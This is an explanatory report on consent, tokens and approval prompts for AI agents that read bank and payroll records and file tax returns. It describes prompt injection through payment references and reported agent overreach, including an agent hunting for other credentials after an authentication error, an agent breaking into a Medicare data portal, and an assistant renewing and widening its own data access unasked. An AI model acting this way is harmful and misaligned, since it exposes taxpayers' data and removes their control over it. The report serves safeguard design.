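# Human approval of AI agents that read financial records and file tax returns: friction and safety

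## What an approval flow is, and the tax-return case

An approval flow is the steps by which software asks a person for permission, records the answer and enforces it. Bank customers know a simple version, in which the bank shows the name and amount of a payment to a new payee and asks for a code before sending the money. AI agents complicate this because a single instruction can set off dozens of actions that the user never spelled out. An agent that prepares a tax return needs bank statements, the employer's record of pay and, at the end, the power to submit a legal declaration. Every request for permission also takes some of the user's time and attention, which designers have to weigh against the protection it provides.

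### Agents, tool calls and permissions

An AI agent is software that uses a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more text) to choose and carry out actions. HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, uses "agent" to mean a human professional who acts for a taxpayer. In this report, "tax adviser" means that person, and "agent" always means software.

A language model by itself only produces text. To act, it writes a tool call, a structured request that names a function and supplies its inputs, such as "fetch the May statement for account A". An ordinary program carries out the request and returns the result as text, which the model uses to produce its next call. Many calls go through an application programming interface (API), which the Institute for Fiscal Studies' *Setting standards for tax software* (2025) defines as a set of rules and protocols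 that lets applications communicate, as when a weather app requests data from a remote server. Other agents operate a web browser instead, clicking and typing as a person would.

Since the surrounding program executes the call, it can first show an approval prompt, a pause in which a person must allow or refuse the action the agent proposes. Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, by default asks the user before it runs a command or modifies a file, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*.

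Tokens and scopes let the bank limit what an agent can do. When a user agrees that an agent may read a bank account, the bank issues a token, a credential that lets software call the bank's service without the user's password. The token's scope is the set of data and actions it permits, such as reading transactions on two named accounts but making no payments. The bank's servers check the scope at every call, so a request to move money fails even if the agent malfunctions and the user clicks "allow", because approving a prompt does not widen the token's scope. Within the scope, the bank cannot tell a useful call from a harmful one. An agent that operates a browser usually avoids this check, because it works in a session the user has logged in to and can do whatever the user could do there.

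Three kinds of permission are easy to run together:

- Consent is the user's agreement that a named party may obtain stated data for a stated purpose and time. One consent can cover many calls.
- Authority to submit is the legal and technical power to send a return in the taxpayer's name. A taxpayer can consent to everything an agent reads and still keep this power back.
- Approval of a single action is a yes to one call with its particular contents: this return, with these figures.

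Someone who agreed in May that an agent could "do my taxes" has not approved the figures it sends in January.

The last term, prompt injection, is an attack in which someone plants instructions in a file or web page so that an agent that reads them carries out the attacker's task instead of the user's. The attack is possible because a language model receives the user's instructions and the contents of documents as one stream of text and cannot reliably distinguish instructions from data. A tax agent reads a fair amount of text written by strangers. Even a bank statement contains some, since whoever sends a payment chooses the reference that appears beside it.

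### One return, 55 calls

The tax-return case involves an employee in the United Kingdom who also takes in £12,000 a year from freelance work and has two bank accounts. The freelance income is below the turnover threshold for Making Tax Digital, the UK scheme that requires digital records and quarterly updates. The threshold is £50,000 from April 2026, £30,000 from April 2027 and £20,000 from April 2028, according to ICAEW, the professional body for chartered accountants in England and Wales. The taxpayer therefore needs to file only one annual return, which for the 2025/26 tax year is due by 31 January 2027, and asks an AI agent to prepare and file it.

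The agent makes 55 calls. Of these, 24 fetch monthly bank statements, 12 from each account, and 12 fetch payslips. Another 18 write entries into the draft return, such as pay, tax already deducted, freelance turnover, expenses and bank interest. One call submits the finished return to HMRC.

About two thirds of the calls (36 of 55) only read information. The 18 entries change a draft that nobody outside has seen, and the taxpayer can freely correct any of them. Only the submission has legal effect, but it includes any errors from the 54 calls before it. A program that prompted at every call would interrupt the taxpayer 55 times. A program that relied on consent and authority alone might ask three or four times (once for the bank accounts, or twice if they are at different banks, once for the employer's record and once for the power to submit) and then let the agent work without further prompts.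 Most practical designs fall between these two.

### What each permission puts at risk

| Permission | Main harm if someone abuses it | Can anyone undo it? | Who would notice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read bank statements | Disclosure of income, spending and habits | No, nobody can call back a copy | Possibly nobody |
| Read the employer's record of pay | Identity theft, including false refund claims | In part: the victim can clear the false claims, but the data stay exposed | The tax authority, or the victim when a strange return or debt turns up |
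| Submit the return | A false legal declaration in the taxpayer's name | In part: the taxpayer can correct the figures, but has already declared them | The taxpayer on reading the return, or the tax authority, perhaps much later |

Disclosure is the hardest of these harms to notice, because the finished return doesn't show whether the agent read more than it needed. A year of statements from two accounts can show where someone shops, which clinic they pay and which causes they give to. If the user withdraws consent, the token stops working and the agent can't use it to read more, but copies already made are unaffected.

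A payslip is less intimate but more useful to a thief, because it can show a name, a tax identifier, an employer and exact pay on one page. Demand for such information is large. In FedScoop's *IRS eyes agentic AI tool to help staffers process potential fraud cases*, Jim Clifford, an official at the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS), said fraudsters try to obtain information from the agency about 1 billion times a month. He also called the agency "99% accurate" at stopping attempted refund fraud by identity theft. That figure is an official's account of his own agency, and it doesn't cover other uses of stolen pay records.

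The usual advice is to withhold identifiers. Flanagan's *4 ways AI can help with your tax return* tells readers of the UK consumer organisation Which? not to enter a National Insurance number or full bank details unnecessarily. PYMNTS's *Can AI Do Your Taxes?* describes a trial in which a tax agent from the AI company Perplexity asked for a Social Security number, the testers declined, and the agent completed the form anyway. But that agent only drafts returns, and a return filed with the tax authority has to identify the taxpayer, so people who want an agent to file for them cannot follow the advice in full.

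Taxpayers are held responsible for a false declaration, whoever made the error. HMRC told Which? that customers remain responsible for the accuracy of their return when they use AI tools, and Flanagan adds that HMRC may fine those who have not taken reasonable steps to check. Ross Martin's *SME tax update 9 July 2026* (2026) reports that HMRC has also proposed a new criminal offence of making reckless, untrue statements or declarations in direct tax. In the United States, former Treasury official Julie Siegel similarly warned in CBS News' *Should you use AI to file your taxes?* that a filer whose AI assistant misreads a form is the one left "holding the bag".

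### Four sources of unauthorised action

Anthropic's engineers list four reasons an agent might take a dangerous action: overeager behaviour, an honest mistake, prompt injection and a misaligned model, which pursues a goal of its own. They wrote that they did not currently see misaligned models in practice. They made the list for a programming tool and assumed that the person giving the instructions is the rightful user. Tax records attract thieves, so a list for a tax agent can't rely on that assumption. The four sources of danger that matter here are an honest mistake, overreach, a hijacked agent and an impostor who controls the agent.

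An **honest mistake** occurs when the agent tries to do what the user asked but gets the facts or the law wrong. One Which? member told Flanagan that an AI tool had correctly worked out the tax on savings interest but had missed that the money was in a cash Isa, a UK savings account whose interest is tax-free. Siegel gave CBS News an American example: a model that reads an IRS form headed "No tax on overtime" may wrongly calculate no tax on overtime pay. In the 55-call case, such an error would be one bad entry among 18. A person can catch it at the approval prompt if the screen shows the entry and they know enough to see the fault. Many people use an agent because they don't know enough, so the prompt gives them little protection.

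**Overreach** is action beyond what the user asked for or allowed, whether from excessive zeal or a goal of the agent's own. Anthropic describes an agent that met an authentication error partway through a task and, instead of asking, began searching configuration files for other tokens it could use. A tax agent that is missing a payslip might similarly use a password saved in the browser to log in to the payroll site. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), an internal OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending broke into an Australian portal for Medicare statistics in June 2026 and retrieved non-public data. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of public models, and OpenAI reported the intrusion to the responsible agency only on 10 September.

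Approval prompts are better at catching overreach than mistakes. Users who know no tax law still know what they asked for, so a request to open an account they never mentioned should look odd to them. But the prompt has to come before the action it is meant to catch. If the designers ask for approval only before the return is submitted, an agent can log in to the payroll site without asking anyone.

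An outsider chooses a **hijacked agent's** actions through prompt injection. The agent still has to make a tool call before it can do damage, for instance by sending the 24 statements to an unknown address, and an approval prompt that shows the true destination gives the user a chance to refuse. The agent's explanation of the call is little help, because the injected text may have shaped it. Anthropic took a similar precaution with its automated reviewer, a model that allows or blocks actions in place of a person. The reviewer receives the user's messages and the bare tool calls without the agent's commentary, so that the commentary cannot lead it to a bad decision.

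An **impostor** is a thief who can give the agent orders because they have taken over the user's account with it or hold the user's unlocked phone. The agent may then carry out every instruction correctly. An approval prompt is no use against this, because the thief answers it. Step-up authentication, a fresh and stronger identity check before a riskier action, can help if the thief cannot pass it. A notice to an address or device that only the real taxpayer controls would at least reveal the theft.

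A prompt can therefore stop the first three in principle, but it can rarely stop the impostor. In practice, someone has to notice the bad request, and Anthropic warns that people who answer many prompts stop paying close attention to what they approve.

### How common such agents are

An Adobe poll reported by CBS News found that about 26% of people were using AI to file their 2025 US tax returns, up from 11% a year earlier. PYMNTS reported that about a quarter of US workers planned to use it. In the UK, a 2026 Starling Bank survey cited by Flanagan found that one in five sole traders used AI for tax and accounting support. We can learn little about agents from these figures, because someone who asks a chatbot what a deduction means may well count as a user, just like someone who hands over a year of bank statements.

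Several of the consumer tools do not file returns. In the PYMNTS trial, Perplexity's Computer for Taxes completed a federal form in roughly 20 visible steps, with a final balance $66 lower than in the version a person had prepared, but it does not submit the return. TimAI, a South African assistant that went live in July 2026, explains rules, does calculations and flags problems but cannot file, pay or communicate with the revenue service (ITWeb, *AI becomes taxman's little helper*, 2026). By contrast, Prime Meridian, an AI-based US service, guides taxpayers through four steps, from uploading their documents to submitting the return (Bramwell, *With the Blessing of Ex-IRS Chief, Prime Meridian Unveils Free Tax Filing*, 2026).

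Tools for professionals hand more of the work to the agent. In March, TaxGPT (2026) announced an agent that reads the source documents, operates the accountant's usual software through a browser and completes individual returns without a person at the keyboard. Accounting Today's *TaxGPT AI agent aims to complete the whole tax return* reports that the accountant must still resolve the items the agent flags and submit the return. In June, a second company, Magnetic, released an agent claimed to handle nearly every aspect of preparing an individual return, according to Gaetano's (2026) *Magnetic launches tax agent with accuracy guarantee*.

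Another US company, Instead, comes closer to having an agent file returns. According to its product page, Instead's *Tax Filing*, once a person clicks "file", the agent resolves remaining errors, verifies the preparer's credentials, transmits the return to the IRS and tracks it until acceptance. The company claims that one person can prepare hundreds of returns in a day, and in a press release Instead (2026) described human reviewers "signing off in minutes". A person still approves every filing. But if the company's claims are accurate and the same person reviews 200 returns in an eight-hour day, each return gets less than two and a half minutes, which leaves little time to find a wrong entry.

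In its *Avi and Agent2Agent Demo*, the software company Avalara shows agents that file sales tax returns for a merchant, with the merchant's consent, and then set up recurring filings. The merchant can review and change what the agents file. Once the recurring filings start, however, a single consent covers returns whose figures do not exist yet.

The clearest report of a general-purpose agent filing an individual's return comes from India. Mint's *Claude ‘ran like a CA’* recounts a LinkedIn post by Uddeshya Kumar, an information security specialist in Bengaluru. He wrote that Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, had opened the income tax portal, checked his salary against the government's records, fixed a validation error and submitted the return. This is Kumar's own account, and in Business Today's *‘Felt like a CA sitting next to me’* (2026) Claude does less, mostly producing a step-by-step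 guide for him. Both outlets printed his prompt, which tells the assistant to check the declaration, choose verification by a one-time code tied to Aadhaar, India's national identity number, enter the code and submit. The prompt doesn't make clear whether Kumar or Claude typed the code. If Claude did, the agent itself completed the step meant to check that the taxpayer was present.

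## Consent to read bank statements

Before a bank releases statements to an outside company, such as one that runs a tax agent, the account holder normally has to agree twice, once with the company and once with the bank. UK law requires any company that offers to read customers' payment accounts to register with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the financial regulator. Someone who builds a tax agent at home therefore has to connect it to a bank through a registered company.

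### From the request to the first statement

Suppose both of the taxpayer's accounts are at the same bank. The consent then goes through six steps:

1. The taxpayer tells the agent's company which bank it is. Open Banking's *Customer Experience Guidelines*, part of the UK standard for sharing bank data, require companies to ask this first, because banks differ in the data they can supply.
2. The company shows a consent screen with the data it wants and how long it wants access. If the taxpayer agrees, the company sends the same request to the bank's server, which records it.
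3. The company redirects the taxpayer to the bank's own website or app to log in, so neither the company nor the agent sees the password. The bank must use strong customer authentication, which means two independent proofs of identity, such as a password and a code from a phone.
4. The bank lists the accounts, and the taxpayer ticks the ones to share.
5. The bank sends the taxpayer back to the company with a short-lived code, and the company's server exchanges the code for a token. The code travels through the taxpayer's browser, where another program might copy it, but a thief can't use it without the company's own credentials.
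6. The agent asks for the statements, and the bank checks each call against the agreed accounts, data and dates.

Payments NZ's *Browser Based Redirection* sets out similar steps for New Zealand, in much the same order. Payments NZ developed its guidelines from the UK ones.

One token usually covers many calls, so the taxpayer goes through these steps once and the agent can fetch all 24 statements. A token can also be limited to one exact request. If the surrounding program stores the token and attaches it to each call, the language model never sees it, so instructions hidden in a payment reference can't trick the model into revealing it.

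### What the consent screen contains

Open Banking's *Consent* (2026) lists five elements of a customer's explicit agreement to share account data. The table applies them to the tax return.

| Element | What it covers | Sample wording |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Why the company needs the data | "To prepare your 2025/26 tax return, we need to read the transactions on your accounts." |
| Direct benefit | What the customer gets | "You will get a draft return with your freelance income, expenses and bank interest filled in." |
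| Data request | What the customer shares | "Account names, and all transactions from 6 April 2025 to 5 April 2026, for the accounts you choose. We cannot make payments." |
| Duration | How long access lasts | "We will collect the data once. Our access ends after 24 hours, or sooner if you cancel it with us or your bank." |
| Agreement | The customer's decision | "Do you agree to share this data on these terms?" |

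The sample gives separate limits for how long access lasts and how far back the data go. The two are easy to confuse, but a company with access for a single day could still copy several years of transactions.

The five elements don't cover whether a language model will read the statements, or whose model it is. Companies can put this information in a separate privacy notice, which many people won't open. A better screen for an agent would add a line such as "A language model run by [company] will read your transactions, keep them for [period] and not train on them."

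### Handing over the password

The taxpayer could skip these steps by giving the agent the bank password. A token specifies the institution, account, types of data and length of access, as FS-ISAC's *Financial Data Needs Its USB* explains, while a password has no such limits. The two methods also look very different to the bank.

| | Token | Customer's password |
|---|---|---|
| Who the bank sees | The registered company | Apparently the customer |
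| What the agent can read | The agreed accounts, data and dates | Everything the customer can see |
| What the agent can change | Nothing, if the token only permits reading | Whatever the customer can, unless the bank asks for a further check |
| How the bank can limit use | Slow or block one company's calls | Look for unusual sessions and block them |
| How access ends | The customer or bank cancels one token | The customer changes the password |

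An agent that works in a browser where the customer has already logged in also counts as using password-based access, even if it never learns the password.

The Financial Data Exchange (FDX), a nonprofit with about 200 member organisations, maintains the main North American standard for sharing financial data. Its exploration brief, *Agentic AI, Open Finance, & Technical Standards* (2026), gives the example of a bank that notices a surge of sessions in which someone logs in, opens the transaction history and exports it. Some of these sessions come from assistants that customers have authorised, and others come from unauthorised scrapers, programs that copy data from web pages. The bank has no standard way to tell them apart, so blocking the traffic also shuts out its customers' assistants.

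Some large model providers prohibit this kind of access, and their tools refuse user requests to log in to a bank and collect transactions. But open-source tools can do it. At a webinar in July, FDX (2026) said banks were seeing more of this traffic and found it harder to detect than older scraping from cloud servers.

There is a reasonable case for the password. It works at any bank with a website, with no registered company in between. If the agent and its model both run on the taxpayer's own computer, the statements may reach fewer parties than they would through a token. The trouble is that the same password may also let the agent pay people or change the customer's contact details, and overreach and prompt injection become much more dangerous with those powers. There may also be no company to hold responsible if the agent goes too far. (HMRC, for its part, bans people from sharing their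 sign-in details.)

### Three roles for an agent

FDX distinguishes three roles that an agent can play in data sharing.

As an **API client**, the agent replaces a script that a developer wrote. A company that used to collect transactions every night with fixed code might let an agent decide which accounts to query, for what dates, and how to handle errors. The bank sees the same company and credentials, so it can't tell that an agent has replaced the script. The tax agent is an API client when it fetches the 24 statements.

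The token's scope limits what such an agent can read, but not how often. In one of FDX's examples, an agent that should check an account once a day starts calling every five minutes and downloads the full history each time. That is 288 full copies a day, and every call is within the agreed scope. A fixed limit on the number of calls may not catch this.

As a **consent manager**, the agent answers requests for consent on the customer's behalf. It may renew expired connections, approve access to more data or cancel access.

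As a **user of the customer's credentials**, it logs in with the password, as described above.

FDX warns that a single agent may move between roles in one session. Suppose the tax agent has a token for the 2025/26 tax year and decides it needs an invoice payment from March 2025. The bank refuses the request because the payment predates that tax year. If the browser has saved the taxpayer's password, the agent could log in to the bank's website and read the payment there, bypassing the limits on the consent screen.

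### Choosing how much to share

For a single return, one-off access is usually the better choice. The tax year ended on 5 April 2026, so no new transactions can appear in it, and the taxpayer has to consent and log in to their bank only once. Continuing access would help an agent that keeps accounts through the year, but it would also show the agent everything the taxpayer spends after the tax year ends.

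Continuing access is also less useful for old statements, because the UK exemption from repeated strong authentication covers only the balance and 90 days of transactions, according to Hogan Lovells' *SCA-RTS*. If the agent goes back in January 2027 for a payment made in August 2025, the taxpayer has to log in to the bank again. A well-designed agent would collect the whole year's transactions at the first connection.

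Limiting consent to a date range adds no prompts, because the company puts the dates in its request and the bank enforces them. But if the range is too short, the taxpayer has to consent again.

Leaving out an account can cut the number of statements exposed from 24 to 12. If the second account only earns interest, the taxpayer could type in the year's total instead. But the agent would then miss any payment a client had made into that account. The UK standard also has separate permissions for money coming in and money going out, so the taxpayer could share only the credits on a savings account. But the same permissions apply to every account in a consent, so this requires a second consent and a second bank login.

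According to Open Banking, the UK service covers online payment accounts, so some savings accounts aren't available this way. The taxpayer can upload statements for those accounts instead, but has to download each one by hand first. An upload gives the agent access only to the files in it.

The bank can enforce limits on the type of data a company reads, but not on the purpose it reads them for. The token returns the same transactions whether the company uses them to find deductible expenses or to judge whether the customer can afford a loan, so only law and contract hold the company to its stated purpose. Payments NZ's *Account Information core journeys* tells companies to request only the types of data their service requires, but permission to read transactions still covers payments to a clinic as well as payments for printer ink.

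Consent is harder to limit to a specific purpose with agents than with ordinary apps. In an example from FDX, a customer authorises an assistant to read a current account for budgeting, then asks whether they pay too much for insurance. The assistant decides it needs more of the account history than it has permission to read. Requiring a new consent for every new question would give the customer a stream of prompts, but an original consent that covers "managing your finances" would hardly limit the assistant. FDX also worries that agents will go back to using passwords if token-based access is too rigid.

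### The 90-day login

Under the EU's second Payment Services Directive, which the UK had written into its own law, customers had to repeat strong authentication with their bank every 90 days to keep a service connected to their account. Someone with accounts at two banks would do this about eight times a year.

Many customers evidently didn't re-authenticate after 90 days. Finextra's *FCA boosts open banking by removing 3 month re-authentication requirement* reports that a trade association told the FCA companies were losing around 20–40% of customers at the 90-day mark. eMarketer's *UK regulator streamlines open banking by axing 90-day re-authentication mandate* puts the loss at over 50%, citing the news site AltFi.

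Neither figure is strong evidence. The trade association's members may well have wanted the rule gone, and eMarketer's number is second-hand. The figures also mix customers who gave up in annoyance with customers who had stopped using the service. For people who had forgotten that a company could still read their account, losing the connection was a benefit. Still, if 20% of customers, the low end, left at each of four renewals, only 41% would remain after a year, though the rate would probably fall as the less interested customers dropped out.

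The FCA changed the rule on repeated bank logins on 29 November 2021. Its *PS21/19* (2021) gives the aim as removing barriers to growth, innovation and competition. PwC's *FCA clarifies safeguarding and SCA requirements for payment and e-money firms* adds that the FCA considered the repeated login a burden that could hold back the use of open banking. Since 26 March 2022, banks have been able to skip the login after the first connection. Instead, a company that collects data without the customer actively requesting it must ask the customer to reconfirm consent every 90 days. Bird & Bird's *The FCA sets out final rule changes to its strong customer authentication* notes that one reconfirmation can cover several accounts. Finextra's *FCA's amendment to the 90 day PSD2 rule comes into effect* describes the customer's choice as "yes" or "no".

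The EU kept the bank login but, since July 2023, has required customers to repeat it only every 180 days. Banks there must normally allow access without one in between, whereas UK banks may choose whether to do so. The European Banking Authority, which drafted the change, had found that banks applied the earlier, optional exemption inconsistently and that some required a login for every access. It presented 180 days as a balance between security and convenience.

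For a customer with two banks, a year of continuing access used to require about eight bank logins. It now requires about four in the EU, or about four yes-or-no answers in the UK if one answer covers both banks. Answering is quicker than logging in, but it doesn't test whether the customer is present, as a bank login does. A "yes" in the company's app could come from an agent or from anyone who can open the app, including a thief with the customer's unlocked phone.

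### An assistant that renews its own access

FDX describes a consumer who tells an assistant to connect a bank account to a financial app and "keep it connected". Twelve months later the assistant renews the access without asking. Six months after that, the app requests access to investment accounts for a new feature, and the assistant approves this too because it seems to fit the consumer's goals. Three years after the first instruction, nobody has asked the consumer about any of this access.

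Whether this could happen depends mostly on the assistant's ability to log in, because access to a new account normally requires another login at the institution that holds it. The assistant could log in if it has the password and can read the codes sent to the customer's phone, which is plausible for an assistant that runs on the phone. Without both, the request would stop at the login page and the customer would find out.

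Renewal is much easier for the assistant. Under the UK's present rule, it would press "yes" in the app about 12 times in three years, and the bank might never ask for a login. Under the EU rule, it would have to get through about six bank logins in the same period. The EU rule is more annoying, but it protects better against an assistant renewing consent in a person's place. The UK rule assumes that a person gives the answer, which was reasonable in 2021.

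FDX notes that the assistant could be a feature of the app that requests the data. The company that wants the data would then supply the software that decides whether the customer agrees to share it, which is a conflict of interest.

FDX argues for letting an assistant handle some consent requests because constant requests wear people out, and a customer who has to answer all of them gains little from delegating. This is a good reason not to ask about every data call, but it is weak in this example, where the assistant widened access once in three years and the customer would have had to answer only one prompt.

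A sensible compromise would let the assistant renew access to the same accounts and data until a fixed end date, but let only the customer widen that access, using step-up authentication. FDX mentions both time limits on delegation and step-up authentication as ideas under discussion. The tax agent doesn't need the power to renew, because its access ends after a day.

### What FDX did next

FDX invited comments on the brief until 29 May 2026 and received 30 submissions, totalling more than 500 pages. It presented the main themes on 16 July. The brief's six challenges had become seven problem areas, with one for password-based scraping and another for agents that act on accounts as well as read them. In its slides, *Agentic AI & Open Finance*, FDX said that respondents agreed on the problems but disagreed on the solutions.

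Respondents disagree about whether agents need an identity of their own. Some want a signal showing which agent acted, or who operates it, so that a bank can trace a mistake. Others think existing contracts and registration are enough, since an agent has no independent standing and the company behind it is responsible. Contracts and registration work well for an agent with a token, but they don't help when the agent logs in with a password, because there may be no contract with anyone.

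Speakers at the webinar also disagreed that a broad instruction amounts to consent. Ankit Agarwal of Skyfire, which builds identity and payment tools for agents, called mandates based on a consumer's intent "dubious", because meanings blur over a long conversation and the customer and the data recipient may understand them differently. According to FDX, Nate Soffio of the identity company Prove preferred to mark the moment when open-ended chat turns into a deliberate authorisation. For a tax agent, "do my taxes" would start the conversation, and the consent screen would mark that moment.

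The proposals included delegation with a stated purpose and time limit, and finer control over what a token permits. FDX planned to choose priorities in August and September and begin formal standards work in October, possibly including a version of its API for agents. FDATA, a fintech trade group, has proposed sorting agents' activities into Read, Instruct and Transact, and allowing standing authorisations for suitably limited transactions, according to The Paypers' *FDATA white paper outlines agentic fintech governance*.

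### Revoking access and deleting data

A UK customer can cancel access through the company or the bank, and the standard provides a dashboard for each. In Payments NZ's similar design, the customer sees when each connection began and when it will expire, selects one and confirms the cancellation.

Cancelling consent stops future requests for data but, as with any app, doesn't delete the copies the company already has. FDX points out that someone who disconnects a bank from a payments app probably doesn't expect the app to delete their account number.

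With an agent, it is harder to work out what to delete. The company may have the original statements, a database of transactions and a log of the conversation. The agent may also have written a note such as "pays for physiotherapy every month". Some agents store passages in a vector store, a database that represents text as lists of numbers so the agent can find passages related to a question. Deleting the 24 statements leaves the rest in place unless the company has kept track of what it made from them. If it has used the statements to train a model, there is no single record to remove.

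FDX asked respondents what revocation should mean in such cases and whether technical standards should define it. Its standards have historically left data retention and deletion to contracts and regulation.

In the UK, a taxpayer who wants the copies deleted should ask for that separately. Open Banking notes that explicit consent under the payment rules differs from consent under data protection law, so cancelling a bank connection is not a request for erasure. The company may also have a legal reason to keep some records. The taxpayer should save a copy before asking, because HMRC requires self-employed people to keep their records for at least five years after the filing deadline, or until 31 January 2032 for this return.

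### When the statements reach a model provider

A company that offers a tax agent often doesn't run the language model itself. FDX divides an AI product into the app that the customer sees, the program that coordinates the work, the tools that fetch data and the model, and notes that a different company may supply each part. If someone connects a bank account to ChatGPT, OpenAI receives the data and runs the model. If a tax company builds its agent on another firm's model, that firm may also receive the text of the statements.

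FDX calls this the "third-hop" problem. The bank knows the tax company and may have a contract with it, but the model provider may be outside that arrangement. The provider has to follow the bank's conditions only if the tax company's contract passes them on. How long the provider keeps the text and whether it may train on it also depend on terms the taxpayer probably hasn't seen. Cancelling the bank's token doesn't affect any of this.

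The tax company can reduce the exposure by sending the model less data. FDX suggests asking the model to categorise a merchant code, a short number for a type of business, instead of giving it the customer's transactions. This would work for many card expenses but less well for freelance income, because clients usually pay by bank transfer and the useful information is in the payer's name and the reference. An ordinary program could still add up the interest, match payments to a list of invoices, and send the model only the few it can't identify. Running the model on the taxpayer's device or the tax company's own servers would avoid sending data to an outside provider.

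### Rules that may change

In the United States, section 1033 of the Dodd-Frank Act gives consumers a right to their financial data. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued a rule in October 2024 under which a company's permission to collect data would last at most a year unless the consumer renewed it. The bureau reopened the rule in August 2025, and that October a federal court in Kentucky barred it from enforcing the rule until it had finished reconsidering. In July 2026, the Financial Data Exchange (FDX) still described the regulatory framework for data access and AI as "emerging". For now, the limits on an American tax agent's access to financial data come largely from agreements between companies.

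Since 2023, the EU has been working on two sets of proposals, one of which would replace the payment rules. In the European Commission's original version, the bank would authenticate the customer only at the first connection, and the company reading the data would then do so every 180 days. Negotiators reached a provisional agreement on the payment package in November 2025. The other proposal, on financial data access, would extend sharing beyond payment accounts to products such as savings, investments and pensions, some of which matter for a tax return. Its prospects look poor. *AI's Back Door to Finance* (Nolan, 2026), an opinion piece from 25 November, says that Europe is abandoning its plans to open up financial data and that American technology companies could gain the most.

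The UK's FCA plans a framework for AI agents in finance that covers their identity, delegated authority, accountability and execution, according to PYMNTS's *UK’s FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026). The part on delegated authority could settle whether an agent may answer the 90-day consent question for its user.

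## Consent to read employer income

The taxpayer's bank statements show 12 payments from the employer, but these are net pay, the amount left after deductions. A tax return needs the pay before tax and the tax the employer deducted. An agent can't reliably work these out from net pay, because the employer may also have deducted pension contributions, student loan repayments and National Insurance. The agent therefore needs one of three other sources.

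| Source | Who agrees | Identifiers that come with the figures | How access ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| A document the user uploads | The user alone, by uploading it | Name, national identifier, employer's tax reference | The agent has only the file, so the user must ask the company to delete it |
| The employer's payroll system | The employee, and in practice whoever runs the system | The same, often with a home address, payroll number and the bank account for wages | The employee changes the password or cancels the token, or the employer closes the account |
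| The tax authority's record | The taxpayer, through the authority's own sign-in or form | The same, for every job and often for several years | The taxpayer removes the authorisation |

### Uploads and payroll systems

Uploading documents is the simplest method, but only the user checks whether the recipient is suitable. The National Association of Enrolled Agents (NAEA, 2026), which represents federally licensed tax advisers in the United States, warned taxpayers not to put Social Security numbers or W-2s (the annual US statement of pay and tax) into unsecured or unverified AI systems. The warning came in a press release promoting its directory of members, so the association had a commercial interest in making it. But the IRS also bars its own staff from entering sensitive taxpayer data into generative AI tools, according to TaxProf Blog's *IRS Adopts Generative Artificial Intelligence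 Policy* (2026).

The agent also has to read the document correctly. Tax professionals say chatbots often misread figures on less standard forms such as the 1099, which reports income other than wages, according to PYMNTS's *As Tax Deadline Approaches, Consumers Are Going to AI Before Filing*. A user who uploads one clear annual statement can check its few figures in a minute.

In the running case, the agent makes 12 calls to fetch payslips. The taxpayer could replace these with one call to fetch a P60, the certificate of a year's pay and tax that a UK employer gives each employee. This would reduce the total from 55 calls to 44. The P60 would also reveal less than the payslips, which show how pay varied from month to month. Some payslips also list union subscriptions, sick pay or deductions ordered by a court.

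A payroll system can supply the same documents without the user having to find them. But the UK open banking rules cover payment accounts, not payroll, so the agent's company can use a token only if the employer's payroll provider offers one. Otherwise the agent has to log in as the employee, which carries the same dangers as using a bank password. Many payroll sites also let employees change the account that receives their wages, so a hijacked agent could divert the next month's pay.

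### Adviser access to HMRC's record

HMRC already has the figures, because employers report pay and tax to it under Pay As You Earn (PAYE), the system for deducting income tax from wages. Tax advisers can see them in an online service called the Income Record Viewer. HMRC's *Get access to the Income Record Viewer for agents* lists what the adviser gets for each client:

- PAYE information for the current tax year and the four before it
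- every job, with its dates, PAYE reference, pay and tax
- student loan repayments collected through payroll
- taxable benefits such as a company car or medical insurance
- the latest tax code, with its allowances and deductions
- state and private pensions
- underpaid tax and other debts collected through the tax code

ICAS's *HMRC launches new Income Record Viewer Service* explains that, to get access, the adviser first adds the client by National Insurance number and date of birth. The adviser then sends the client a link. The client signs in to HMRC with their own credentials and accepts the request, a step HMRC calls a "digital handshake". According to HMRC's *Authorise an agent for taxes that use the digital handshake*, the link expires after 21 days, and clients can remove the authorisation in their online tax account.

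Someone who steals a client's National Insurance number and date of birth still can't open the record through the Viewer without the client's agreement or a registered adviser's existing access. The handshake doesn't authorise an adviser to act for the client with HMRC by phone, webchat or post. An older authorisation, such as the paper form 64-8, lets an adviser discuss the client's affairs but doesn't give access to the Viewer.

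The taxpayer's own AI agent can't use the Income Record Viewer directly, because it requires an account for tax advisers. An adviser could use an agent to operate it in a browser. The service is view-only, so someone has to re-enter the figures in the tax software. *The income record viewer*, an article in the UK magazine Tax Adviser, suggests keeping a screenshot to support them. A taxpayer without an adviser can look up the same kind of information in their personal tax account and give the agent only the figures it needs.

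### Authorisations for IRS records

US taxpayers use separate forms to let someone see their tax records and to let someone act for them. Form 8821, Tax Information Authorization, lets a named person or company see records for stated taxes and years. Form 2848, Power of Attorney, appoints a representative to deal with the IRS. The IRS's *11.3.3 Disclosure to Designees and Practitioners* defines a representative as an individual, so a taxpayer can't appoint software. An agent that only reads income doesn't need a power of attorney.

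A tax adviser who only needs to discuss a return has narrower options. The taxpayer can name the adviser in the return's "third-party designee" field or give consent to IRS staff by phone after identity checks. In August 2026, the IRS removed a five-business-day processing time for Forms 2848 and 8821 from its staff manual, so a filer close to the deadline can't rely on that figure.

### IRS records inside AI assistants

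TaxStatus, a Dallas company that retrieves IRS records for financial advisers, has released a connector that makes the records available in compatible assistants, including Claude, ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot. Almazora (2026), in *TaxStatus, Nitrogen plug into Claude and ChatGPT in advisor AI push*, reported the release on 10 November. The connector uses the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for linking AI assistants to outside tools and data. An adviser can ask the assistant about one client or all of them at once.

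TaxStatus says that each client must authorise access, that the adviser's firm decides which AI tools receive the data, and that every request is logged with its purpose. The client typically authorises access with Form 8821 and can revoke it, according to BriefGlance's *TaxStatus Aims to End Tax Season Chaos With New Data-Driven Tools*. TaxStatus gives advisers a template for requesting consent by email, with a link for the client to follow. Jump, which makes an AI assistant for financial advisers and uses TaxStatus data, says the adviser has access after a one-time consent and identity check. TaxStatus also advertises ongoing monitoring of IRS accounts, so a single consent can cover much more than one year's return.

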